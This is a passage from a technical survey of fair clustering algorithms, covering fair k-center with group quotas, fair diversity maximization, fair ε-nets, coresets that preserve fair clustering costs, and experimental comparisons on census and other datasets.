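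They also tested how unfair ordinary greedy selection can be. From 14 photographs of doctors, half of them women, it chose summaries of four photographs in which three or all four showed women. On 25,000 census records, from 8,291 women and 16,709 men, they required 200 centres of each sex. The largest distance from a record to its nearest centre had the same order of magnitude as without quotas. But two simple heuristics did about as well. One runs the greedy rule on each group separately, and the other runs it once and skips groups whose quota is full.

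The heuristics aren't guaranteed to come close to the best choice of centres. Suppose group A has one person at 0 and one at 100, group B has one person at 0, and each group gets one centre. Running the greedy algorithm separately on each group may choose the two people at 0 and leave the third 100 away. Choosing the person at 100 from A and the person at 0 from B covers everyone at distance 0.

### Better ratios and larger data

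An older algorithm already had a ratio of 3, but in the same experiments it took 230 seconds on average for 250 points, while the new one never took more than a hundredth of a second. Jones, Nguyen and Nguyen (2020), in *Fair k-Centers via Maximum Matching*, achieved a ratio of 3 for any number of groups, with a running time proportional to the size of the data. Their algorithm greedily picks candidates more than 2r apart until everyone is within 2r of one. In the best solution, whose radius is r, no two candidates can share a centre, so each has its own centre within r. The algorithm can therefore always match the candidates to groups with free places, and replacing each candidate with a nearby person from the matched group adds at most r to the 2r.

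No polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that ratio of 3 unless P = NP. *On the Hardness of Approximation of the Fair k-Center Problem* (Thejaswi, 2026) proves this by reduction from a version of k-center that has the same limit, in which some points need a centre nearby but cannot be centres themselves. The reduction puts these forbidden points in group B, adds one extremely remote point to B, and gives B a quota of one. Any good solution must use B's only centre for the remote point, so it cannot choose any of the forbidden points. The best ratio for ordinary k-center is 2, so the quotas worsen the worst-case guarantee even with two groups and a single required centre from one of them.

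For k-median and k-means, the best fast algorithms have much weaker guarantees, with approximation ratios of about 7.1 and 256 for exact quotas in general metric spaces. *Approximation Algorithms for Fair Range Clustering* (Hotegni, Mahabadi and Vakilian, 2023) handles quotas given as ranges, which set a minimum and maximum number of centres for each group. Overlapping groups are a bigger obstacle here than they were for balanced clusters. If groups overlap and each needs at least one centre, even deciding whether some k people can meet the quotas is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm can guarantee any ratio.

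When a dataset is too big to hold in memory, an algorithm must decide whether to keep each person's record as it arrives. *How to Solve Fair k-Center in Massive Data Models* (2020) gives an algorithm that reads the data twice and keeps the ratio of 3. For algorithms that read the data only once, *Fair Range k-center* (Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen, 2022) lowered the ratio from 17 to 13, and *Improved Streaming Algorithm for Fair k-Center Clustering* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lowered it to just over 5. The 2025 algorithm keeps an arriving person only if nobody already kept from the same group is within 2r. Any two people kept from one group are therefore more than 2r apart and cannot share a centre in the best solution, so the algorithm never keeps more than k people per group. It picks the final centres from the people it kept.

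### The most diverse subset under quotas

Fair diversity maximization, or FairDiv, maximizes the smallest distance between any two chosen points, subject to the quotas, whereas fair k-center chooses centres that are close to everybody. Kurkure, Shamo and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Algorithms for Fair Max-Min Diversification in R^d*, give the example of an Illinois court that wants jurors from neighbourhoods far apart. In their illustration, ordinary diversification returns mostly white jurors.

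Most recent algorithms start from a linear program that *Improved Approximation and Scalability for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (2022) introduced. For a target distance γ, it gives each person p a fraction x(p) between 0 and 1. The fractions in each group must add up to at least the group's quota, and those inside any ball of radius γ/2 to at most 1, because two people in one such ball are less than γ apart. To choose people from these fractions, *Rounding the Ball LP for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (Mestre, Trinh and Wirth, 2026) draws a person with probability proportional to x(p), discards everyone in that person's ball, and repeats. The smallest distance between chosen people is at least half the optimum, which is the best possible factor unless P = NP. With probability at least one half, every group gets at least (1 − ε) of its quota, so a few runs are enough.

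The theorem requires every quota to be at least 4 ln(2m)/ε². For two groups and a shortfall of at most 10%, each quota must be at least 555. If a lender chooses 100 of the 1,000 applicants, 20 of them from group B, the theorem guarantees only 10 from group B. Small subsets therefore need an algorithm that meets the quotas exactly. The algorithm in *Local Search for Fair Max-Min Diversification* (Mahabadi, Narayanan and Sivashankar, 2026) starts with any set that meets the quotas and looks for a chosen person who is too close to another. It replaces that person with someone from the same group, removes anyone the newcomer is too close to, replaces those people within their own groups, and so on. The paper proves that some chain of at most 2^(m−1) additions always reduces the number of badly placed people.

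| Method | Smallest distance, compared with the optimum | Quotas | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Improved Approximation and Scalability* | at least 1/(m + 1) | exact | polynomial |
| Kurkure and colleagues | just under 1/2 | approximate, on average | almost proportional to the data |
| Mestre and colleagues, first method | at least 1/2 | within a factor 1 − ε, if large | polynomial |
| Mestre and colleagues, second method | at least 1/4 | exact | exponential in k |
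| Mahabadi and colleagues | at least 1/6 | exact | polynomial in the data, doubly exponential in m |

With two groups, the oldest method in the table guarantees a third of the optimum while meeting the quotas exactly. The newer methods that also meet the quotas exactly have better guarantees only when there are more than two groups.

To save time, Kurkure and colleagues first shrink the data by running a k-center algorithm on each group and keeping all the centres. They call the result a coreset, but in a different sense from the one used here. It is unweighted and only has to contain one good diverse subset that meets the quotas. It need not give accurate objective values for other solutions.

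Diversity is also a weak substitute for coverage once there are quotas, because the objective depends only on the distance between the closest pair. If all the members of group B live on one street, any 20 of them are close together, and the other 80 people chosen only have to be about that far apart, so an optimal subset could leave out half the state.

### Summaries that hit every large region

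The third objective is based on how many records each region of the data holds, not on distances. An ε-net is a subset with at least one member in every region of a given kind, such as a rectangle, that contains at least a fraction ε of the data. If the 1,000 applicants are plotted by income and debt and ε = 0.05, every rectangle that holds at least 50 applicants must contain a chosen one. Databases use such summaries to answer queries about a region without scanning every record. *On Fair Epsilon Net and Geometric Hitting Set* (2025) introduced fair ε-nets, which must also contain each group in a prescribed share.

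One method in that paper draws a random sample and then adds people from the groups that are short. The additions raise the bound on the size by a logarithmic factor. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Stratified Fair Range Summaries*, fix the number from each group first and then draw at random within the group. If the shares match those in the data, the size bound is the same as for an ordinary ε-net:

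size = O((1/ε) · (d · log(1/ε) + log(1/φ))),

where φ is the permitted probability of failure and d, the VC dimension, measures how complicated the shapes can be. The number of people in the data does not appear.

Changing the groups' shares can require a larger summary. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the summary's size must grow with the largest ratio of a group's share in the data to its share in the summary. Suppose the 800 applicants from group A in the loan data fall into 16 separate regions of 50 people, with nobody from group B in them. The summary then needs 16 people from A, one from each region. Keeping the original shares of 80% and 20% adds 4 people from B, for a total of 20. Equal shares require 16 people from B, for a total of 32, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as many.

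An ε-net can miss any region that holds fewer than 50 people, so it may skip an isolated minority that k-center would have to cover. The group shares apply to the summary as a whole, so the definition allows every representative of group B to come from one region.

### Quotas and balanced clusters together

To achieve both kinds of balance, an algorithm has to choose centres that meet the quotas and then assign people so that each cluster meets its bounds. *Doubly Constrained Fair Clustering* (Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to combine the two, for k-center. It counts only centres that have people assigned to them, because an algorithm could otherwise fill a quota by naming a woman as a centre and assigning nobody to her.

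If the clusters are balanced first, meeting the quotas at most doubles the largest distance from a point to its centre. Any two members of a cluster of radius R are at most 2R apart, so any member can become its centre. If the quotas call for more centres than there are clusters, the algorithm splits a cluster and divides the members of each group as evenly as possible among the new centres. A cluster may then miss its bounds by up to 2 people. If the quotas are met first, balancing the clusters afterwards can increase the largest distance without limit. In the four-point example, meeting the quotas does not increase this distance, but balancing the clusters then increases it more the further apart the two groups are.

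The same pattern appeared on 20,000 census records grouped by sex. Quotas alone barely raised the clustering cost, but some clusters fell more than five times as far outside the bounds as they did under ordinary clustering. Meeting both the quotas and the bounds gave about the same clustering cost as balancing the clusters alone.

The approach that starts from the quotas had a ratio of 8. Funk, Hennes and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Factor Approximations for Doubly Constrained Fair k-Center, k-Median and k-Means*, reduce it to 4, and their method also gives the first constant ratios in polynomial time for k-median (10.081) and k-means (about 325). It reconciles the two demands in four steps:

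1. Choose centres that meet the quotas, using an existing algorithm.
2. Separately, solve a linear program for balanced clusters in which anyone may be a centre and people may be split between centres.
3. Move the people from the program's centres to the quota centres.
4. Assign each person to a single centre by solving a flow problem, which makes a cluster miss its bounds by at most 2 people.

The third step works because the people at each of the program's centres already have the right mix. Splitting them in fixed proportions, or adding several such portions together, keeps the mix within the bounds. No quota centre ends up with an empty cluster, because each one is also a person whom the program has assigned to one of its centres, and it receives a share of the people there. If no quota centre was assigned to one of the program's centres, all the people there go to the nearest quota centre.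 For k-center, let λ be a radius large enough for the program to have a solution and for everyone to be within 3λ of a quota centre. Each person travels at most λ to one of the program's centres and at most 3λ from there to a quota centre, which gives the factor of 4.

### Head-counts, weights and approval rates

Fair k-center with quotas of 80 and 20 chooses 100 of the 1,000 loan applicants, exactly 20 of them from group B. It also guarantees that every applicant's distance to the nearest chosen person is at most three times the smallest maximum distance that any subset meeting the quotas could achieve. That nearest person may come from the other group.

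The subset does not record how many people each member stands for. In the earlier example with 999 points at 0 and one at 1, k-center with two centres picks one point from each place, so the outlier makes up half the subset. Weighting each centre by the size of its cluster corrects this but can distort the group shares, because the whole cluster then counts towards its centre's group. If the 20 centres from group B each had a cluster of 25 people, group B would carry half the total weight instead of a fifth. Balanced clusters do not prevent this, since a centre from group B then stands mostly for people from group A.

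Approval rates can also change. Group B has 150 refused applicants and 50 approved ones, but an algorithm can meet its quota of 20 with refused applicants alone. A simple remedy is to treat each combination of group and label as a separate group. Quotas of 40 approved and 40 refused people from A, and 5 and 15 from B, reproduce the original rates, while quotas of 10 and 10 for B would give both groups the same rate. The ratio of 3 still holds because the four groups do not overlap. The quotas control only how many people of each kind the subset contains, so a k-means cost or a training loss computed on those 100 people can still be far from its value on all 1,000.

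## Coresets that preserve the cost of fair clustering

Running a fair clustering algorithm on a small subset and trusting the result for the full data requires a coreset built for fair clustering. An ordinary coreset does not account for people who must be assigned to a centre other than their nearest to satisfy the group bounds.

### Two good summaries with a bad union

The obvious repair is to keep the definition of a coreset and swap in the fair cost, meaning the cost of the cheapest clustering that meets the group bounds. Schmidt and colleagues found that one cannot safely merge summaries that satisfy this definition. Their example has two datasets of eight people each, with the colours at opposite ends. With numbers added, it looks like this:

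| | At position 0 | At position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 4 red | 4 blue |
| Second dataset | 4 blue | 4 red |
| Both together | 4 red, 4 blue | 4 red, 4 blue |

Suppose there are two clusters and each must contain as many red people as blue. In the first dataset, every red person shares a cluster with a blue person 1,000 away, so the k-median cost is at least 4 · 1,000 = 4,000 wherever the centres are. Suppose a summary replaces the four red people with one point of weight 4 at position 10, perhaps because the algorithm rounds positions. This changes the cost of any clustering by at most 4 · 10 = 40, or 1%, so the summary is a valid coreset for the fair cost, with ε = 0.01. Suppose also that the summary of the second dataset is exact.

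On the union of the two datasets, centres at 0 and 1,000 give two balanced clusters with a cost of 0. On the union of the two summaries, the same centres give a cost of 40, because the red point of weight 4 still lies at position 10. The true cost is 0, so no choice of ε allows an error of 40.

### A guarantee for every assignment constraint

Schmidt and colleagues solve the problem with a stricter definition. An assignment constraint is a table F with a row for each centre and a column for each group, and the entry F(i, g) is the number of members of group g at centre i. Write cost(P, F, C) for the lowest cost of assigning the people in P to the centres C in exactly these numbers. If no assignment fits the table, the cost is infinite. A weighted set S is a fair coreset of P if, for every set C of k centres and every table F,

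(1 − ε) · cost(P, F, C) ≤ cost(S, F, C) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, F, C).

An assignment may divide the weight of a point in S among several centres.

The faulty summary violates this definition. The table that assigns four red people to a centre at 0 and four blue people to a centre at 1,000 has cost 0 on the first dataset and 40 on the summary. Although each cluster in this table has only one colour, the table matters for balanced clustering because the best balanced clustering of all sixteen people divides the first eight this way.

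The definition does not involve α or β, but it covers every choice of them. A clustering meets the group bounds exactly when each entry of its table lies between α_g and β_g times the total of its row. The fair cost is therefore the smallest value of cost(P, F, C) over the tables that meet the bounds, so a coreset that is accurate for every table is also accurate for the fair cost. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants go into two clusters that must both have the 80:20 mix of the full data. One centre gets b members of group B and 4b members of group A, with b between 0 and 200, so 201 tables qualify. Bounds of 15% and 25% admit more tables, but the same coreset covers them, so a user can change the bounds without building a new one.

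The same coreset also works for other rules about how many members of each group a cluster contains. One example, from *Coresets for Clustering with Fairness Constraints* (Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi, 2019), is that every cluster must include at least one member of every group. If groups overlap, the row total no longer equals the size of the cluster, so the table needs another column for that size.

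The definition also constrains the weights. Every table that fits the loan data has a total of 200 in the column for group B. The weights of the coreset's group B points must therefore add up to exactly 200, since otherwise the coreset's cost for such a table would be infinite. A fair coreset thus reproduces each group's share of the total weight exactly, although it may contain any number of points from group B.

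### Merging and streaming

Fair coresets in this sense can be merged. Let S₁ be a fair coreset of P₁ and S₂ a fair coreset of P₂, and write P and S for the two unions. Fix any centres C and any table F. The cheapest assignment of P that fits F places some people from P₁ and some from P₂ at each centre. Counting them separately gives two tables with F₁ + F₂ = F, and

cost(P, F, C) = cost(P₁, F₁, C) + cost(P₂, F₂, C).

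(If one part had a cheaper assignment for its table, the whole would have one too.) Assigning S₁ by F₁ and S₂ by F₂ is one way to assign S, so

cost(S, F, C) ≤ cost(S₁, F₁, C) + cost(S₂, F₂, C) ≤ (1 + ε) · cost(P, F, C).

For the lower bound, start from the cheapest assignment of S. It splits F into two tables F₁′ and F₂′, which may differ from F₁ and F₂, and

cost(S, F, C) = cost(S₁, F₁′, C) + cost(S₂, F₂′, C) ≥ (1 − ε) · [cost(P₁, F₁′, C) + cost(P₂, F₂′, C)] ≥ (1 − ε) · cost(P, F, C).

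The proof applies the guarantee to the tables of the two parts. These tables can be as unbalanced as the all-red and all-blue clusters in the example, so the guarantee must hold for unbalanced tables as well as balanced ones.

Merging coresets lets a program summarise records that arrive one at a time. *Fast, Space-Optimal Streaming Algorithms for Clustering and Subspace Embeddings* (2025) describes the standard method, merge-and-reduce. The program compresses each block of records into a coreset. Whenever it has two coresets at the same level, it compresses their union into one coreset at the next level. Taking the union adds no error, but every compression does. Ten million records in blocks of 10,000 make 1,000 blocks and ten levels of merging, so if each compression is accurate to 1%, the final error can reach about 12%. To keep the final error to ε, the program must limit the error of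 each compression to roughly ε/log n, which requires larger coresets.

This works as long as records are added and never removed. *Fair Clustering in the Sliding Window Model* (Cohen-Addad, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies streams in which only the most recent records count, and shows that no streaming algorithm can then achieve a finite approximation ratio without violating the group bounds. This is probably because meeting the bounds exactly requires exact counts of each group, which a small summary cannot keep up to date as old records expire.

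### Moving nearby people of one group together

Schmidt and colleagues adapt the grid method, which moves all the data points in a cell to one location, by storing a separate count for each group. If a cell holds 30 members of group A and 7 of group B, the coreset gets two points at the same location, with weights 30 and 7. The fair coreset therefore has at most one point per group for each point in the ordinary coreset.

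The method is accurate only if people move short distances. For k-means, Schmidt and colleagues require the squared distances that people move to add up to at most ε²/16 times OPT, the optimal cost of ordinary k-means. For ε = 0.1 that is 1/1,600 of the optimum. To see why this is enough, fix any centres C and any table F, and list each person's distance to their assigned centre as one long vector. The length of the vector is √cost(P, F, C). Let everybody keep their centre after the move, so that the head-counts still fit the table. The move changes the vector by at most (ε/4) · √OPT in length, and OPT is no larger than cost(P, F, C), because rules about who goes where can only raise the cost. By the triangle inequality, the new cost is at most

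(1 + ε/4)² · cost(P, F, C) < (1 + ε) · cost(P, F, C).

Exchanging the roles of the original and the moved data gives the lower bound.

A practical advantage of this construction is that every person has a known representative. If a clustering of the coreset sends 20 of a point's 30 units of weight to one centre and 10 to another, any 20 of the 30 people that point represents can go to the first centre and the rest to the second. All 30 belong to the same group, so each cluster gets the same number of people from each group as in the coreset clustering.

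The drawback is the coreset's size. The movement allowance is so small that the grid must be very fine, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features d. The bound on the coreset's size contains a factor of 1/ε^(d+2), which is 100 million for six features and ε = 0.1. In practice, Schmidt and colleagues used BICO, an existing program that builds coresets by moving points, and set it to keep 200 points per cluster instead of relying on the bound.

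### One coreset for each combination of groups

Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi split the data by each person's combination of groups before compressing them, because two people who belong to exactly the same groups are interchangeable in every table. This gives Γ parts, and within each part the table reduces to a list of cluster sizes, h₁ to h_k. If each part has a coreset that is accurate for every set of centres and every list of sizes, then by the merging argument the union of these coresets is a fair coreset of the full data.

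This reduction turns fair clustering with any number of overlapping groups into clustering with fixed cluster sizes, but it makes the coreset larger by a factor of Γ. In the paper's census data, sex and marital status give nine groups and Γ = 14 combinations. Each further attribute can multiply Γ by the number of its values, so a coreset that covers many attributes may be as large as the data.

Splitting the data first also helps small groups, because the error bound then holds separately for each combination of groups. The method that moves points within a grid limits only their total movement, most of which could come from a small group.

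For each part, Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi adapt an older method for ordinary clustering. It starts from an approximate clustering, draws rays from each provisional centre in many directions, and moves every person to the nearest ray. The remaining task is to compress people who lie on a line. This is fairly easy in ordinary clustering, because the people assigned to each centre form one unbroken interval of the line, but when cluster sizes are fixed, a cluster could in principle be split into many pieces along the line.

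For k-means they are not. Let c and c′ be the positions of two centres along the line, with c < c′. Suppose a person at x goes to c′ and a person at y, further right, goes to c. If the two change places, the cost changes by

(x − c)² + (y − c′)² − (x − c′)² − (y − c)² = −2 · (y − x) · (c′ − c),

which is never positive. Centres need not lie on the line, but by Pythagoras a centre's height above it adds the same amount for every person the centre receives, and the number of people is fixed. Repeated exchanges therefore lead to an optimal clustering in which the leftmost h₁ people go to the leftmost centre, the next h₂ people to the next centre, and so on. The k clusters form k intervals.

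Under k-median, a cluster can split into separate pieces. For example, suppose four people are at −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line, one centre is at 0, another is 10 units above it, and each centre must receive two people. The total distance is smallest, at 2 + 10.2 + 10.2 = 22.4, when the lower centre receives the people at −1 and 1 and the upper centre receives those at −2 and 2. The upper centre's cluster then lies on both sides of the lower centre's cluster. If the lower centre instead receives the two people on the left, the total is 23.2.

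Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi prove by induction that an optimal k-median clustering needs at most 2k − 1 intervals. At least one centre serves a single interval. If that centre and its people are removed, the other k − 1 centres need at most 2(k − 1) − 1 = 2k − 3 intervals. Putting the people back adds their interval and may split one other interval in two, which makes at most 2k − 1.

Because there are few intervals, compression can go wrong in only a few places. The algorithm moves along the line and collects neighbours into a batch as long as their distances from the batch's mean add up to at most ε · OPT/(30k). It then replaces the batch with its mean, weighted by the number of people in the batch. If everybody in a batch goes to the same centre, and the centre lies to one side, the errors to the left and right of the mean almost cancel. At most 3k − 2 batches contain a boundary between intervals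 or the position of a centre, and together they add an error of less than ε · OPT/10. All the others together add less than ε · OPT/5. For k-means, the algorithm keeps two points per batch, chosen to match the batch's weight, mean and spread. A batch that goes to a single centre then has exactly the right cost, so only the k − 1 boundaries can cause errors.

About k/ε^(d−1) rays with k/ε points on each give a k-median coreset with size of order Γk²/ε^d. For k-means, each ray needs k²/ε² points. The coreset's size no longer depends on the number of people, but it grows exponentially with the number of features.

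### Sampling within rings

Random sampling had already removed the exponential dependence on the number of features for ordinary clustering, but Schmidt and colleagues and Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi left open whether it could do the same under group bounds. Importance sampling, which draws points that add more to the clustering cost more often, reproduces the number of people in each region only on average. In *Coresets for Capacitated Clustering via Dual Concentration*, Prabhu, Schwiegelshohn and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with two distant clusters of n/2 people, each with its own centre and room for exactly n/2. If the sample gives one cluster slightly too little weight, some weight from the other cluster has to travel the whole distance between them, and the cost rises enormously.

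Bandyapadhyay, Fomin and Simonov (2020), in *On Coresets for Fair Clustering in Metric and Euclidean Spaces*, avoid the problem by sampling uniformly within small regions:

1. Compute an approximate ordinary clustering.
2. Around each provisional centre, draw rings whose radii double from one to the next. About log n rings are enough to cover everybody.
3. In each ring, and for each group, draw s people at random, where s is of order k · log n/ε³.
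4. Give each of them a weight equal to the group's number of people in the ring divided by s. If there are no more than s, keep them all with weight 1.

Within each ring, the weights for each group add up to the true number of people in that group. Everyone in a ring lies at about the same distance r from the provisional centre, and sampling from a ring of N people causes an error of about ε · r · N. Since r · N is at most the ring's cost in the provisional clustering, the errors across all rings add up to a small multiple of ε times the optimum.

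The hard part is proving that the error within a ring is that small. In ordinary clustering, each person goes to the nearest centre in both the full data and the sample, so the cost is a sum of separate contributions, which a random sample estimates well. With fixed head-counts, each person's centre depends on where everybody else goes, and a sampled person's weight may have to be split. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues follow Cohen-Addad and Li's analysis of clustering with capacity limits, which treats the assignment as a flow of people through a network and the sample as random weights that average 1 for each person. The cost on the full data is never more than the average cost on the samples, because averaging all the sample assignments gives a valid assignment of the full data. Most of the proof shows that the average is also not much larger than the full-data cost.

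With about k · log n rings and s people from each, the k-median coreset has a size of order Γ · (k · log n)²/ε³. The method also works when only the distances between people are known. When the data have coordinates, the size grows only linearly with the number of features.

Braverman, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Uniform Sampling for Coresets*, removed the dependence on n. In each provisional cluster they sample only from about k/ε rings that account for much of the cost. They merge the remaining rings into groups of neighbours and replace each group by two people, the nearest to the centre and the farthest from it. If three people are at distances 10, 14 and 20, the person at 14 counts as 0.6 of a person at 10 and 0.4 of a person at 20, so the two remaining points get weights of 1.6 and 1.4. The total weight is still 3 and the cost is still 16 + 28 = 44. For any other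 set of centres, a group of rings can cause a sizeable error only if a centre lies near it, and k centres can lie near only a few groups.

Later papers draw fewer people from each ring. Braverman and colleagues make every ring accurate by itself, which is more than necessary because only the sum of the errors matters. Huang, Lu and Wu (2023), in *Improved Coresets for Clustering with Capacity and Fairness Constraints*, instead sample from each ring in proportion to its share of the cost. Their proof counts the rings where each centre can noticeably affect the error. A centre very far from a ring is almost equally far from everybody in it, and a centre very close to the provisional centre is almost the same as it. Because the radii double, each of the k centres lies between these extremes for only about log(1/ε) rings. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Coresets for Constrained Clustering*,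 obtain the same coreset size for a wider class of rules, including clusterings that leave out a fixed number of outliers.

Prabhu and colleagues replaced the most awkward part of the proof. Suppose each centre i charges a fee uᵢ, which may be negative, and each person picks the centre where distance plus fee is lowest. Subtract the fees that the centres would collect if they had their prescribed sizes hᵢ:

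Σₚ minᵢ [d(p, cᵢ) + uᵢ] − Σᵢ hᵢ · uᵢ.

For any fees, this is at most the true cost, because in an assignment with the prescribed sizes the fees total Σᵢ hᵢ · uᵢ and nobody pays less than their own minimum. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the best fees make the two equal. Once the fees are fixed, each person's choice no longer depends on anybody else's, so the cost is again a sum of separate contributions that a sample can estimate. Prabhu and colleagues credit ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with pointing out that they should work with these fees, the dual problem, instead of the assignment itself.

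Their method for data with coordinates uses importance sampling again. After drawing the sample, they multiply the weights in each provisional cluster by a common factor so that the weights add up to the cluster's true size.

### How the sizes compare

The table gives the proven sizes without constant factors, and the last three rows also leave out logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of people and d is the number of features. Prabhu and colleagues list the k-median bound for the method of Schmidt and colleagues, who worked out only the k-means case.

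| Work | k-median | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Γ · k · log n/ε^(d+1) | Γ · k · log n/ε^(d+2) |
| Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi | Γ · k²/ε^d | Γ · k³/ε^(d+1) |
| Bandyapadhyay and colleagues | Γ · k² · log n · (log n + d · log(1/ε))/ε³ | Γ · k⁷ · (log n)⁶ · (log n + d · log(1/ε))/ε⁵ |
| Braverman and colleagues | Γ · k³/ε⁶ | Γ · k⁷/ε¹⁰ |
| Huang, Lu and Wu | Γ · k²/ε⁴ | Γ · k²/ε⁶ |
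| Prabhu and colleagues | Γ · k/ε⁴ | Γ · k/ε⁶ |

The factor Γ does not always appear in published bounds. Huang, Li and colleagues omit it from their table's row for fair clustering without outliers but include it in their text, and Huang, Lu and Wu state it in a corollary. Prabhu and colleagues give their bounds for a single list of cluster sizes, and splitting by group combination adds the factor.

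Until 2026, every bound that avoided both n and an exponential in d grew at least as fast as k². *Towards Tight Robust Coresets for k-Medians Clustering* (2025) still lists k²/ε⁴ as the best bound for fair k-median. The new bounds are close to a lower limit set by ordinary clustering. A coreset that is accurate for every list of cluster sizes is also accurate for ordinary clustering, which uses the list with the lowest cost, so in the worst case it cannot be smaller than an ordinary coreset. *Near-Tight Robust Coresets for Clustering in Euclidean Spaces* (Huang, Li and Wu, 2026) gives the optimal size of ordinary coresets as the smaller of k^(4/3)/ε² and k/ε³ for k-median, and the smaller of k^(3/2)/ε² and k/ε⁴ for k-means. For large k, this leaves a gap of a factor of 1/ε for k-median and 1/ε² for k-means, apart from Γ. Huang, Li and Wu add that recent follow-up work by Prabhu and others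 has settled the optimal size for clustering with capacity limits. For data described only by distances among N possible locations, Prabhu and colleagues already reach the optimum, k · log N/ε².

These formulas show how the size grows, but they are poor guides to how many points a user needs. With Γ = 14, k = 3 and ε = 0.1, the smallest k-median bound in the table is 420,000 points before constant factors. The census dataset with those 14 combinations has about 50,000 records, and 262 points were enough for three clusters in the experiments below.

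Small coresets also make it practical to use slower, more accurate algorithms. Bandyapadhyay and colleagues, and later *Clustering under Constraints* (2025), use coresets with algorithms whose running time is exponential only in small quantities such as k. *Relative Error Fair Clustering in the Weak-Strong Oracle Model* (2025) constructs fair k-median coresets for data where accurate distances are hard to obtain.

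### Experiments

Schmidt and colleagues tested their coresets on census records, bank clients and diabetes patients. On samples of 500 to 5,000 people with two clusters, solutions computed on the coreset cost at most 3.5% more than solutions from the full sample. The main benefit was lower running time and memory use. At 26,000 patients, the original fairlet method needed more than the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. On the coreset, they could run a slow algorithm that repeatedly improves the centres under the group bounds. On the diabetes data, its costs were up to 5% lower than those of the best version of the fairlet method.

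Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi ran a larger comparison on four datasets, with three clusters each time. Adult has about 50,000 census records, Bank 45,000 clients, Diabetes 100,000 patients and Athlete 200,000 athletes. To build the coresets, they looked for a small number of lines close to the data instead of drawing rays in every direction, as the theory prescribes. For each coreset they drew 500 random pairs of centres and tables, computed the cost of each pair on the coreset and on the full data, and reported the largest relative error.

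Their baseline was a uniform random sample of the same size, drawn separately from each combination of groups. This is stronger than a plain random sample because it gives every group the correct weight. The results below are for ε = 0.3.

| Data | Objective | Points | Error of the coreset | Error of the uniform sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | k-median | 161 | 4.5% | 15.1% |
| Bank | k-median | 506 | 4.2% | 14.6% |
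| Diabetes | k-median | 6,693 | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Athlete | k-median | 316 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Adult | k-means | 503 | 1.2% | 19.9% |
| Bank | k-means | 230 | 2.7% | 24.8% |
| Diabetes | k-means | 958 | 14.5% | 13.5% |
| Athlete | k-means | 98 | 13.2% | 16.9% |

The coresets' errors were mostly far below the permitted 30%. Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi tried seven values of ε on each dataset with both objectives, 56 settings in all. The uniform sample had a smaller error than the coreset in 12 of them, nine on Diabetes and three on Athlete, but its error varied widely. On Athlete with k-means, its error was 11.5% with 112 points and 152% with 83 points, while the coreset's error stayed at about 13%. The coresets also had smaller errors than BICO in 25 of the 28 k-means settings.

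The coresets performed worse when the data were rescaled. Without rescaling, a feature with large numbers, such as income, dominates the distances, and the data lie close to a few lines. When Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, uniform sampling did better than the coreset in 22 of the 56 settings, including nine on the Adult data, where it had done better in none before. The k-median coreset for Adult at ε = 0.1 grew from 262 points to 22,483, almost half the dataset. On the rescaled Bank data with k-means, the coresets had errors of 15.9% for ε = 0.1 and 15.4% for ε = 0.15, both above the target. Analysts commonly rescale features before clustering, so these results are at least as relevant as those on unscaled data.

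The number of groups also mattered. With a single sensitive attribute that had two values, the uniform sample won in only 4 of 42 settings. Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi suggest that splitting the data into more combinations makes each part more uniform, which helps a random sample.

The time saved depended on the size of the coreset. On the Adult data with ε = 0.1, computing the k-median cost of one table took 7.1 seconds on all the records and 13 milliseconds on the coreset, which took 0.4 seconds to build. On Diabetes with the same ε, the coreset kept about 86,000 of the 100,000 patients and took 141 seconds to build, while computing the cost on the full data took 17.5 seconds. A user would have to evaluate many tables to recover that time, which is possible because the same coreset is valid for all of them.

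Using a coarser setting of ε = 0.5, Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi ran two complete fair clustering algorithms on coresets: the fast fairlet method of Backurs and colleagues and the linear-programming method of Bera and colleagues. They also added a fifth dataset of 2.5 million census records. Including the time to build the coreset, the fairlet method ran 4 to 12 times faster than on the full data, and the linear-programming method ran 15 to 34 times faster. On the 2.5 million records, the linear-programming method took 31 seconds instead of 17 minutes.

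The reported clustering costs with a coreset were mostly between 0.6 and 1.2 times those without. For the linear-programming method on the largest dataset, the cost was only about a third as high. Huang, Jiang and Vishnoi suspect that the library they used to find the initial centres sacrifices accuracy for speed on large data and finds better centres on the coreset. They also warn that using a coreset can shrink the measured cost, so a lower figure does not prove that the clustering is better.

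### Clustering cost and prediction

A fair coreset preserves the cost of clusterings, so, as with an ordinary coreset, the centres of its best fair clustering are nearly optimal for the full data. The guarantee does not cover labels, so the coreset may represent the approved and refused applicants in the loan data in any proportion. Splitting each group by label, as with quotas, doubles Γ from 2 to 4 and makes each group's weighted approval rate in the coreset exactly the same as in the full data.

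Even so, a classifier may learn the wrong rule from the coreset. Suppose the lender approved everyone whose debts were below 50% of income and refused everyone else, and 200 of the 1,000 applicants have ratios of 49% or 51%. If the other ratios are spread widely between 0 and 100%, moving these 200 people to 50% changes the cost of a clustering with a few centres very little. But the coreset then has approved and refused applicants at the same point, so no rule based on the debt ratio can separate them, although a 50% threshold makes no mistakes on the full data. Training a classifier therefore requires a coreset with a guarantee for the training loss, which depends on which side of a boundary people fall rather than how far they are from a centre.

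## Matching the full data while equalising label rates: Fair Wasserstein Coresets

Splitting each group by label preserves the lender's 25-point gap in approval rates. A lender who thinks that gap is unjust wants a subset that has nearly equal approval rates for the two groups but otherwise stays as close as possible to the full data. Fair Wasserstein Coresets (FWC) builds such a subset. It grew out of an older, much simpler correction that needs only four numbers.

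### Reweighing

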